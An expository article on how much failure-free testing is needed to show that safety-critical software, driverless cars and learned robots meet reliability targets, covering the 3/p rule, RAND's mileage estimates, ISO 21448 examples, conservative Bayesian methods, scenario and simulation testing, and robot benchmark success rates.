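Functions that act rarely are much easier to test because their limits are set per demand. Showing SIL 4 at 95% confidence then takes 30,000 demands without a failure, and a laboratory may be able to simulate that many. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency was originally meant to fail in fewer than one in 10,000 demands, which takes 46,000 failure-free demands to show at 99% confidence. But engineers ran a large statistical test only after licensing. According to Littlewood, the tests behind the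 software's approval were intensive but not statistically representative of real demands. The experts agreed that the evidence supported a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands, and a reassessment of the whole plant's safety case found that this was good enough.

### Ten thousand copies for 114 years

A control program can fail on any cycle, so a limit on failures per hour implies a far smaller limit per input. Butler and Finelli consider a requirement typical of aircraft, no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At ten inputs a second, a mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the probability of failure on each input can be no more than $2.8\times10^{-15}$.

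This requirement corresponds to one failure in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculate how long a tester should expect to wait for a single failure:

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure after 114 years would not show that the software met the requirement either. By the $3/p$ rule, 10,000 copies would have to run without failure for 342 years. Butler and Finelli thought that a developer could rarely afford to test more than ten copies. Car fleet operators now have far more than ten, but the bottom row of the table already accounts for that.

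Testing takes less time if the system receives inputs rarely in operation and a tester can run through them quickly. Butler and Finelli find that, at a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input an hour would need 32 years of testing, while one that receives one input a month would need only 16 days. This makes a reactor shutdown system a realistic candidate for statistical testing. The designer of a flight controller or a moving robot cannot reduce the input rate to shorten testing. Someone also has to check whether each output was correct, which may take longer than producing it.

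### Why bugs already fixed do not help much

As developers test a program and fix the bugs they find, the intervals between failures usually grow. Statisticians have built many reliability growth models that are meant to extend this trend and predict the failure rate after the last fix, without lengthy testing of the final version.

Butler and Finelli tried extrapolation on experimental data for six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.0008 over six bugs. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures implies that each fix cuts the rate to about a quarter, and on that trend the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. For a slow system with one input a minute, tested a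 thousand times faster than real time, the waits were still 19 to 66 years. Extrapolation saves some testing, but the last bugs are nearly as rare as the failures that the requirement permits, so waiting for them takes nearly as long as testing the final version.

All this assumes that the trend continues perfectly. In Littlewood's data on a command and control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the predicted time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. The prediction also assumes that the last fix worked, which the earlier history doesn't show.

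### How long a clean record is likely to last

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini considered the future of a system that has never failed. As Littlewood summarises the result, after $t_0$ hours without a failure one can claim only a 50:50 chance that the system will survive another $t_0$ hours. On the simplest assumption of ignorance, that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of a further $t$ clean hours is

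$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

For a 90% chance of completing a future period without failure, the past failure-free record has to be nine times as long as that period. The "effectively no fleet incidents" principle would require the invented fleet to run for 73 million hours without an incident. With no other evidence, a 90% chance of achieving this would require a record of 657 million incident-free hours, which the fleet would take 90 years to drive.

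Littlewood distinguishes the reliability engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before release. Some systems have proved extremely reliable, and the service records of recent civil aircraft supported their makers' earlier claims. Engineers who were just as competent built the Ariane 5 rocket, whose failure Littlewood cites as a counterexample. Testing alone could not have distinguished these cases before the first flight at the failure rates in question.

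### The 275 million miles

The best-known application to driverless cars is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths on American roads per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

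At that time Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years without killing anyone. By the same rule, that record supports an upper limit of 230 deaths per 100 million miles, some 200 times the human rate, so it is almost no evidence of whether the cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

A clean record is also the cheapest case. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances for more demanding questions too, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

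| What the driving should establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it is as safe as a human | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That a car 20% better than human is better, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

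A smaller improvement takes more miles to detect. For a car that is only 5% better than human drivers, the last figure for deaths rises to 215 billion miles.

The required mileage depends on the confidence level. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles would be enough, but a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would then pass half the time. The calculation also treats the human rate as known and fixed, but Kalra and Paddock point out that deaths had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and that many injuries and crashes go unreported. Their rate includes motorcyclists, who die about twenty times as often per mile, so leaving them out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test. The calculation also assumes that every mile is an independent trial with the same risk.

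Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving before release. Their calculation still holds, but fleets have grown. At 25 miles an hour, the hypothetical fleet would cover 275 million miles in 18 months. But it would drive those miles in public service, so people on the streets would bear the risk while the operator gathered the evidence.

### From rear-end collisions to a test distance

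The ISO 21448 example of needless emergency braking, whose benchmark is the distance human drivers cover between rear-end collisions, goes on to apply the rule and derive a test distance. Its formulas need national statistics, so the figures here are invented. If all vehicles in a country cover $M = 600$ billion km a year and $A = 60{,}000$ rear-end collisions happen, the benchmark is

$$B = \frac{M}{A} = 10 \text{ million km}$$

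Where the statistics are uncertain, the example uses the highest plausible $M$ and the lowest plausible $A$, which makes the result stricter.

Two factors then adjust it. If a fifth of the collisions followed justified braking, a factor $\kappa_2 = 0.8$ removes them and the distance becomes 12.5 million km. A safety factor, here $\kappa_1 = 2$, doubles it to 25 million km. The acceptance criterion is therefore

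$$A_H = \frac{\kappa_2}{\kappa_1 B} = \frac{1}{25 \text{ million km}}$$

and the required test distance at 95% confidence, with no unintended braking at all, is

$$\tau = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{A_H} \approx 75 \text{ million km}$$

Fifty test cars, each driving 100,000 km a year, would need 15 years to cover the required distance. Stopping after 25 million failure-free km, the distance in the criterion, would give only 63% confidence that the criterion is met.

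So far the example has treated every unintended braking as if it caused a collision. ISO's 2019 document corrects this with a simulation in which two cars follow each other at the same speed and the first brakes without cause. The simulation draws the gap between the cars and the second driver's reaction time from known distributions. Repeating it many times at each speed gives the share of runs that end in a collision. If that share is one in ten, the test distance falls to 7.5 million km, and the 50 cars finish in 18 months. The required distance is proportional to the share, so if the true share is one in five, the cars have driven half as far as they should.

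The kilometres also have to resemble real driving. The 2019 document gives a sample plan with half the driving by day, 35% at night and 15% at dusk, and 5% each in fog, snow and heavy rain. (Its weather shares add up to 97%.)

One way to justify the limit is to require that the system cause no more rear-end collisions than it can prevent. Betschinske and colleagues point out that emergency braking does not prevent all such collisions, so if a system prevents half of them, the limit should be halved and the test distance doubled. The example covers only unintended braking. The developer has to repeat the whole derivation for failures to brake for a real obstacle, which are also hazardous.

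For cars that drive themselves, the same derivation gives test distances too long for anyone to drive. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. The draft suggested that a similar amount of real-world driving "seems appropriate" as for today's assistance systems, which a driver supervises all the time. A car without that supervision has more ways to cause harm and should need more evidence. The suggested amount looks feasible for developers, but the $3/p$ rule does not support it.

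### How the assumptions break

All these numbers depend on conditions that testers often fail to meet, and usually the failure makes the machine look safer than it is.

The calculation treats the test as a random sample of real use. Ladkin shows that even a small difference between the two can invalidate it. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its critical job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The software's operating records will usually contain no example of that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even if every other input matches the records exactly. In another case, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. No amount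 of failure-free operation without a jammer nearby would have revealed this problem.

The trials also have to be independent. If the invented fleet's 30,000 failure-free encounters were with the same 300 commuters at the same junctions, they might count as perhaps not much more than 300 trials. Independence is also hard to show for software that keeps data from earlier operation. Ladkin describes a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, over three times the SIL 3 requirement in the table. But a fault can build up in the system's memory long before anything fails, so one hour is not a fresh trial. A complete run from start-up to shutdown might be, but probably no two runs ever had the same inputs with the same timing, and nobody could show that future runs will resemble past ones. Ladkin considers the claim close to impossible to establish. The rule suits functions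 that reset after each demand, such as some reactor protection systems. A driverless car is more like the operating system, because it tracks the people around it from moment to moment.

A failure-free record supports a claimed rate only if someone would have noticed a failure. If reviewers catch half the failures, the test has to be twice as long to support the same rate. In road tests of emergency braking, it can be hard to tell whether an intervention was false, because the sensors have limits and the driver or the system has already changed what would have happened. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) warns that such subjective judgements can bias the results. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a learned braking system that spent its first 10 million km in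 shadow mode, in which the car logs each decision to brake but does not act on it. Experts reviewed every logged decision, and others checked them independently. This is a thorough way to find false braking, but it would not find a hazard that the system missed, because a missed hazard produces no decision to review.

The last condition is that the software stays the same, which it almost never does in driverless cars. Retraining a learned component can change its response to any input, including those it used to handle well. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that an update has introduced a fault that causes a failure once in 100 demands. That possibility alone contributes an average failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand, and failure-free operation of the old version does not reduce it. The engineers can reduce it only by testing the new version or by showing that the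 update could not have affected the behaviour.

Frequent updates therefore limit how low a failure rate a fleet can demonstrate through failure-free operation. The invented fleet drives 560,000 hours in four weeks. If it receives a new release every four weeks and the count restarts each time, a perfect record can support SIL 1 but never SIL 2, however many years the fleet operates. In its 2019 document, ISO expects the distance between unintended behaviours to grow as engineers remove bugs and to drop when they add features. It has the developer decide before testing what will restart the distance count.

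Restarting the count of failure-free operation after every software change may be too strict. Zhao and colleagues describe a possible argument for carrying evidence over from earlier versions. If a simpler safety system that does not learn keeps the car safe and is left unchanged, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learned parts evolve. They call this only a first approximation, because new driving software creates different kinds of dangerous situations, which the safety system may handle less well.

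### One behaviour

Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails to give way to cyclists less than once in 10,000 encounters requires about 30,000 encounters without a failure, even though this is a modest claim about a single behaviour. One car with five encounters a day would need over 16 years to complete them, 20 test cars would need ten months, and the whole fleet would need three days. The limit based on tolerating one injury a year was one failure in 36,500 encounters. Supporting it requires 110,000 failure-free encounters, or 11 days for the fleet.

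If one cyclist in 10,000 tows a trailer, the 30,000 encounters will include about three trailers. A car that misjudges half of all trailers would have a 22% chance of recording no failures. To make the same claim about trailers alone, the fleet would have to meet 30,000 of them, which would take 82 years at about one a day.

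## Combining field testing with simulation and prior evidence

Testers can tow a trailer behind a bicycle on a test track, drive the car towards it repeatedly, and separately measure how often trailers appear in traffic, instead of waiting 82 years to meet 30,000 trailers on the road. The failure rate is the frequency of the trigger, here a trailer, multiplied by the chance that the car fails when it meets one. Betschinske and colleagues call this calculation decomposing the hazardous behaviour. If one cyclist in 10,000 tows a trailer and the car misjudges fewer than one trailer in 100, trailers cause fewer than one failure per million encounters with cyclists. Showing this on the road would take three million encounters. On the track it takes about 300 passes without a failure for 95% confidence, or 370 if the traffic count is also an estimate, because its uncertainty adds to that of the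 track test.

The track result holds only if the staged trailers resemble the ones people tow on real roads, including in the rain. Other ways to shorten a field test also replace some of the driving with an assumption, so they are only as reliable as the evidence for that assumption.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The $3/p$ rule ignores everything engineers knew about the car before the test. For example, they may have thoroughly verified a simple run-time monitor that can stop the car when the learned components go wrong. Bayesian inference can use such knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has evidence that detailed, so an assessor has to make up some of the details, and these can decide the result when failures are rare.

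Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to driverless cars, the assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate $X$ is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and a floor $p_l$ that no real car could beat, since even a perfect driver can have a tyre burst:

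$$\Pr(X \le \epsilon) = \theta, \qquad \Pr(X \ge p_l) = 1$$

Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident, after the test, that the rate is below the required limit $p$. For a test without failures, this worst prior has only two points. It puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$, because a car that barely misses the limit is the hardest bad car to expose. After $n$ clean miles, the confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

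$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

With $\theta = 0.9$ the logarithm is 0.75, so a test whose goal is far stricter than the limit needs about $0.75/p$ failure-free miles instead of $3/p$. Zhao and colleagues take the American traffic death rate from the RAND study as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the goal, which reduces the required distance from RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million. For the hypothetical claim of one failure in 10,000 encounters, 20 test cars would need 75 days instead of ten months.

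The saving depends almost entirely on $\theta$. In the table, the figures for 10% and 90% are from the paper, and the same formula gives the others:

| Confidence beforehand that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence in meeting the goal gains almost nothing over the RAND figure, and one who starts with 95% needs no test. The goal also has to be well below the limit for prior confidence to shorten the test. If it is only 20% below, the requirement even at 90% confidence is $3.7/p$, more than under the ordinary rule. No amount of failure-free driving supports a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it. An assessor with more evidence can state more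 detailed prior beliefs, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the conservative answer then approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

### Confidence nobody earned, and the first failure

In the 69-million-mile example, somebody has to be 90% sure, before the car drives on public roads, that it will kill fewer than one person in nine billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at earlier systems that passed similar verification and finding the fraction that proved free of dangerous faults over long service. The assessor then lowers that figure to allow for doubts about the comparison. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point to formal procedures used in nuclear risk studies for questioning experts, and advise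 repeating the calculation wherever several values of $\theta$ are defensible. But Betschinske and colleagues find no standard method for turning expert knowledge or experience with earlier vehicles into a prior, and until one exists they recommend a prior that favours no failure rate over another.

The assessor cannot detect an inflated $\theta$ from the test, because the driving record looks the same whatever value the evidence justified. If the evidence justified only 50%, 69 million clean miles leave the assessor with 68% confidence, not 95%, and if it justified only 10%, with 19%.

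A failure during the test greatly increases the miles required. For a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car with one death on its record needs 3.88 billion miles at $\theta = 0.9$, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. If the limit is the human death rate, the same formula raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the worst prior changes after a failure. It now assigns the good cars the lowest failure rate allowed, $p_l$, which the paper sets at one death in $10^{15}$ miles, so a death is strong evidence that this car is not one of the good ones. The two stated beliefs allow for a car with a failure rate that low, though few engineers would believe in one.

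Salako and Muhammad show that the kind of failure matters too, using the example of a safety monitor that can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. Suppose the assessor has stated a lower bound for the two error rates combined but not for each one. If the monitor then errs once and the log records which error it was, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. No number of error-free decisions restores it, because the stated beliefs are consistent with a good monitor never making that particular error. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of error-free decisions is enough to restore confidence. An assessor with the less detailed log therefore ends up more confident than one who started with the same beliefs but knows which error occurred. If there is evidence for a separate lower bound on each error rate, a finite number of error-free decisions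 is enough even when the log records the kind of error.

The same method shows how much of a clean record still counts after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles. At 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than a new car would need if the assessor were 90% confident that it met its own goal. At 25 miles an hour, the hypothetical fleet of 2,000 cars covers 14 million miles in the four weeks between releases. Even a 1% doubt about each update therefore requires more driving than the fleet can do before the next one.

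### Why falling disengagement counts do not establish safety

Deaths are too rare to show a trend, so companies and researchers have looked at disengagements, when control passes from the car to its human safety driver. Disengagements are frequent, though they have generally become rarer, and companies have to report them in places such as California. In a 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They found that the forecasts, once corrected for past errors, could help a company plan its testing, but they warn against using the forecasts to judge safety.

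A disengagement count measures the car and the safety driver together. Sometimes the car detects a problem and hands over control, and sometimes the driver takes over unprompted, perhaps only because the car braked uncomfortably. If neither detects a dangerous situation and it ends well by luck, it is not counted. Drivers also pay less attention as the car improves. Suppose a car creates 100 dangerous situations a year. Its driver intervenes in 90 of them in the first year but, after months of uneventful supervision, in only 45 in the second. The company can report that disengagements have halved, although the car still creates as many dangerous situations and the number nobody catches has risen from 10 to 55.

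Even if disengagements were counted perfectly, a trend over earlier releases would not show whether the latest change worked. The one legitimate use Zhao and colleagues see is that a forecast from cleaned-up data could supply the prior confidence for a conservative Bayesian calculation. The forecasts would first have to prove reliable at levels such as 99%, which researchers have rarely checked. If regulators rewarded low counts, companies would have a reason to reduce disengagements without making the car safer.

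### Adding up risk over scenarios

Developers can also divide driving into scenarios, such as a cyclist riding beside a turning car, and estimate how much risk each contributes. The UN's assessment method for automated driving takes scenarios as its starting point. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the calculation. For each scenario, multiply its exposure $E$ (how often it occurs per hour), the probability $C$ that it ends in a crash, and the severity $S$ of that crash, then add the products over the whole operating domain:

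$$R = \sum_i E_i\, C_i\, S_i$$

With invented figures for three scenarios:

| Scenario | Times per hour | Chance of a crash | Serious injuries per crash | Serious injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist beside the turning car | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, with a trailer | 0.00005 | 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
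| Total | | | | 0.5 |

Over the invented fleet's 7.3 million hours a year, this comes to between three and four serious injuries. Cyclists towing trailers contribute as much to that total as all other cyclists, although they are 10,000 times rarer. The exposures can come from recorded traffic and the crash probabilities from simulation or track tests, so nobody has to wait for real crashes.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) use a simple model in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* to show that testing selected scenarios can find faults faster or more slowly than random driving, depending on where the fault is. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 types of scenario, one of which is a cyclist with a trailer. That type gets 100 tests, whereas 10,000 random encounters with cyclists would include about one trailer. But if the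 fault is in a common manoeuvre that makes up a fifth of all encounters, random testing tries it 2,000 times and the scenario plan only 100 times.

### The scenarios nobody listed

A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the sum. If the developer had not thought of trailers, the total in the table would be 0.4 instead of 0.5, and nothing in the calculation would look wrong.

Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite and want to link Europe's separate scenario databases so that testers can search them together. Larger collections help but still miss rare scenarios. A scenario that occurs on average once every 100,000 hours has a 37% chance of being absent from 100,000 hours of recordings, yet the fleet would meet it about 73 times a year. Researchers can calculate this chance for any given frequency, but Betschinske and colleagues found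 no published threshold for how complete a list of scenarios has to be.

Zhao and colleagues point out in a 2025 paper that the risk remains unknown even at 100% coverage, because coverage measures how much of a list has been tested, not how often the car fails in use. Tests also leave gaps within each scenario. A tester may try cyclists at 10, 15 and 20 km/h and assume that the car behaves similarly at 17. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that this assumption does not hold in general, and a survey that found no method for guaranteeing it.

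The most direct way to put an upper bound on the failure rate from unlisted scenarios is to drive in conditions nobody selected and count the failures that occur outside the list. The $3/p$ rule applies again, so if there are no such failures in a million representative hours, the upper bound on their rate is about three per million hours.

### Oversampling the hard cases

When testers know which cases are hard, they can simulate them far more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If $f(x)$ is how often case $x$ occurs in real traffic and $g(x)$ is how often the testers simulate it, each failure counts with the weight $f/g$, and the estimated failure probability over $n$ runs is

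$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it does not.

Suppose testers put a trailer into half of 1,000 simulated encounters with cyclists, although only one real cyclist in 10,000 tows one. Each run with a trailer then has a weight of one in 5,000. If the car fails in 250 of these runs and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is $250/5{,}000/1{,}000$, or one failure in 20,000 encounters, with an apparent margin of about 11% either way. Ordinary random simulation would need nearly seven million runs for the same precision.

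That margin covers only the failures that the testers knew to look for. The other 500 runs represent all ordinary traffic, and the absence of failures in them rules out little. If low sun made the car fail in one ordinary encounter in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no such failure in 500 runs, even though that failure rate is 20 times the whole estimate. The estimate also depends on $f$, which varies from city to city. And if the simulated car fails for half the trailers while the real one fails for all of them, the estimate is half what it should be, and adding more runs won't correct it.

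On real roads, the equivalent is to choose demanding routes. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had used importance sampling this way to justify a shorter road test. Too many properties of a route could affect the car (curves, weather, traffic, light), and failures may be common on a route without the route causing them. The exception is that testers can safely leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be inactive.

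### How far to trust the simulator

A simulator that is easier than real driving misses real failures and gives testers false confidence. One that is harder, or unrealistic in some other way, produces false alarms, and engineers waste time on failures that no real car would have. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of this gap between simulation and reality. Earlier research had found that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that failures found in simulation may reappear only partly on a physical vehicle.

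Of the 235 studies, 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 studies (26%) used more than one kind of measure, such as what the sensors detect, how the car behaves and whether it crashes. Many tried to make images or traffic more realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that greater realism of this kind does not by itself establish that simulated and physical tests would pass and fail the same cars.

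Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose directly comparing the failure probabilities estimated in simulation and on the road. The difference between the two estimates has three parts: chance in the simulated sample, chance in the road sample, and the simulator's bias. More simulation reduces only the first. In their worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but they get only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%. They meet the 95% requirement only after improving the simulator, which then produces a rate of 2.9%.

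The testers then run 50,000 scenarios in simulation and obtain a failure rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval applies only to the simulated car. The road estimate of 3.4% is outside it, and the 500 road scenarios are compatible with rates from about 1.8% to 5%.

Near misses at 3% are also an easy case for checking a simulator. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 encounters, a tolerance of two percentage points is 200 times the rate itself. 500 road scenarios would probably contain no such failure, so a simulator in which the car never failed would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that trust in a simulator for rare failures also has to come from prior evidence about the quality of its physical models and its development.

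### The Darmstadt review

Betschinske and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reviewed the methods for shortening field tests in 2025, with funding from the automated-driving business of the car supplier Continental. They rated each method on four criteria. Can anyone calculate how much driving it saves? Does it threaten the validity of the result? Is anything still missing before developers can use it? And does it work on a black box, without knowledge of the system's internals? They stress that the ratings are subjective. In words, with "good" always the favourable end, the ratings for the main methods are:

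| Method | Saving can be calculated | Validity | Ready to use | Works on a black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the behaviour | good | fair to good | fair to good | poor to good |
| Sequential testing | good | fair | good | good |
| Bayesian statistics | good | poor to good | poor to good | good |
| Demanding routes | poor to good | poor | poor | fair to good |
| Extreme value analysis | good | poor to good | fair | poor to good |
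| Virtual field test | good | fair | poor | poor |
| Scenario-based testing | fair to good | fair | fair | poor to good |

Unlike a fixed test, sequential testing lets testers evaluate the data continuously and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the car. It helps most when a few failures occur. It can be shorter than the shortest failure-free test at 99% confidence only if the developer accepts a more than 92% chance of rejecting a car that is good enough.

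Extreme value analysis estimates collision rates from near misses. Engineers record how close every encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones and extend it to zero distance. In published trials, the estimates agreed with traffic statistics after much less driving than a conventional test needs, though they varied with the measure of closeness. The method assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. A car that gives ordinary cyclists plenty of room but does not detect trailers at all would produce few near misses from which to estimate its collision rate.

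In a virtual field test, engineers replay old sensor recordings through new software, so a fleet that updates every month does not have to repeat all its driving. This works while the hardware stays the same, but a new camera or mounting position changes what the car would have recorded. The review found no published method for converting old recordings to match new hardware, although one supplier announced such a system in a 2021 press release. Recorded traffic also cannot react if the new software brakes earlier than the old.

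The review concludes that none of the methods is both broadly accepted and fully developed, and that none can fully replace field testing. Even scenario-based testing, which most researchers expect to dominate, needs field data to find the scenarios and check that none are missing.

Later work has improved the combination of simulated and real tests. The basic method is to run the same cases in both, measure the average difference, and use it to correct a much larger set of simulated results. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this for automated driving and a four-legged robot, and needs significantly fewer real tests for the same confidence. If simulation is plentiful and its results have a correlation of 0.9 with the real ones, the standard formula gives about a fifth as many real tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a related method to obtain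 valid confidence intervals for robots. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, add bounds that stay valid no matter when the tester stops. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses easier-to-run substitute tests to predict which scenarios will make the real system fail.

These methods correct a simulator's bias where real tests can reveal it, so they suit a robot that fails in one attempt out of ten. When failures are rare, the correction is itself a rate that the real tests may be too few to measure. If the real car fails in one encounter out of 1,000 and the simulated car never does, there is a 74% chance that 300 paired tests will show no difference between them. Showing that the simulator misses a real failure in fewer than one encounter out of 10,000 takes about 30,000 real encounters, as many as would be needed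 without a simulator.

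## Testing learned robots: what success rates show and do not show

Researchers rarely give a learned robot anything close to 30,000 real trials. Such a robot runs a policy, a trained program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. To evaluate a policy, researchers have the robot attempt each of several tasks a fixed number of times and report the share of attempts that succeed. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) uses 10 to 20 trials per configuration and counts a trial as a success only if the robot completes the whole task. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) uses ten runs per task and gives partial credit on long tasks, so a robot that completes one of the three steps in cleaning a table earns 0.33. The reported score of 86.6% on that task is therefore the average credit per run, not the share of tables fully cleaned.

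On five benchmarks in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the top policy succeeds at least four times out of five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. General language models hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every model built for robots. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, controlled a two-armed robot and was the first model to tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt in tests by the robotics company XDOF, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). XDOF's six robot stations run in parallel and complete 480 trials a day, and people label the collisions. By contrast, in EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials*, the language model wrote the robot's programs beforehand and took no part in the trials. *RxBrain* (2026) and *LM-X* (2026) test models built for robots.

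| Test on real robots | Tasks | Trials per task | Average success | Lowest collision rate the trials could exclude, if none collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 30 | 92.1% | 1.2% |
| RxBrain | 3 | 100 | 87% | 1% |
| LM-X | 7 | 20 | 73.5% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 | 30 | 41.2% | 0.6% |

The averages are not comparable, because each test has its own tasks, and small changes in a task can matter a great deal. With a five-fingered hand, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. (Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, has since introduced its successor.)

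The highest figure comes from the robotics company Generalist, whose GEN-1 model averages a 99% success rate on simple tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. The company does not give the number of trials behind that average. It does report runs without a failure, ranging from 86 T-shirts to more than 1,800 blocks and including one of 200 boxes. A robot that folded 99% of boxes correctly would have only a 13% chance of folding any given 200 boxes without a failure. GEN-1 may be better than 99% at boxes, or the company may have picked a good run to show. A run picked afterwards can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

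### From 300 clean trials to injuries per year

If none of RxBrain's 300 trials had included a collision, the $3/p$ rule would support only the claim that the collision rate is below about 1% per trial, at 95% confidence.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 household robots, each doing 50 tasks a day, would do 18.25 million tasks a year. At the 1% limit, the fleet would have 182,500 collisions a year, mostly with table legs and cupboard doors. If one collision in 1,000 injured a person, the robots would injure about 180 people a year. The true number could also be zero, because 300 trials without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of either 1% or zero.

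If people will tolerate one injury a year from the whole fleet, the limit is one collision in 18,250 tasks, and showing it takes about 55,000 collision-free trials. The answer depends heavily on the assumed harm per collision:

| Collisions that injure someone | Injuries a year at a 1% collision rate | Clean trials needed for one injury a year | Time at 480 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 5,500 | 11 days |
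| 1 in 1,000 | 180 | 55,000 | 16 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 1,800 | 550,000 | 3 years |

A company that wants the answer could run the trials for sixteen weeks, provided it doesn't change the policy during them. GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's score on XDOF's test within two months, so a developer would face pressure to replace the policy before the trials ended.

### Failing at the task and failing dangerously

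A robot fails at a task when it does not do what someone asked, and it fails dangerously when its behaviour can injure someone. Either can happen without the other. A robot that freezes with a cup in its gripper has failed at the task but probably hurt nobody. If it instead knocks over a child on its way to put the cup in the sink, it can still complete the task, and the trial counts as a success if the scorer checks only where the cup ended up.

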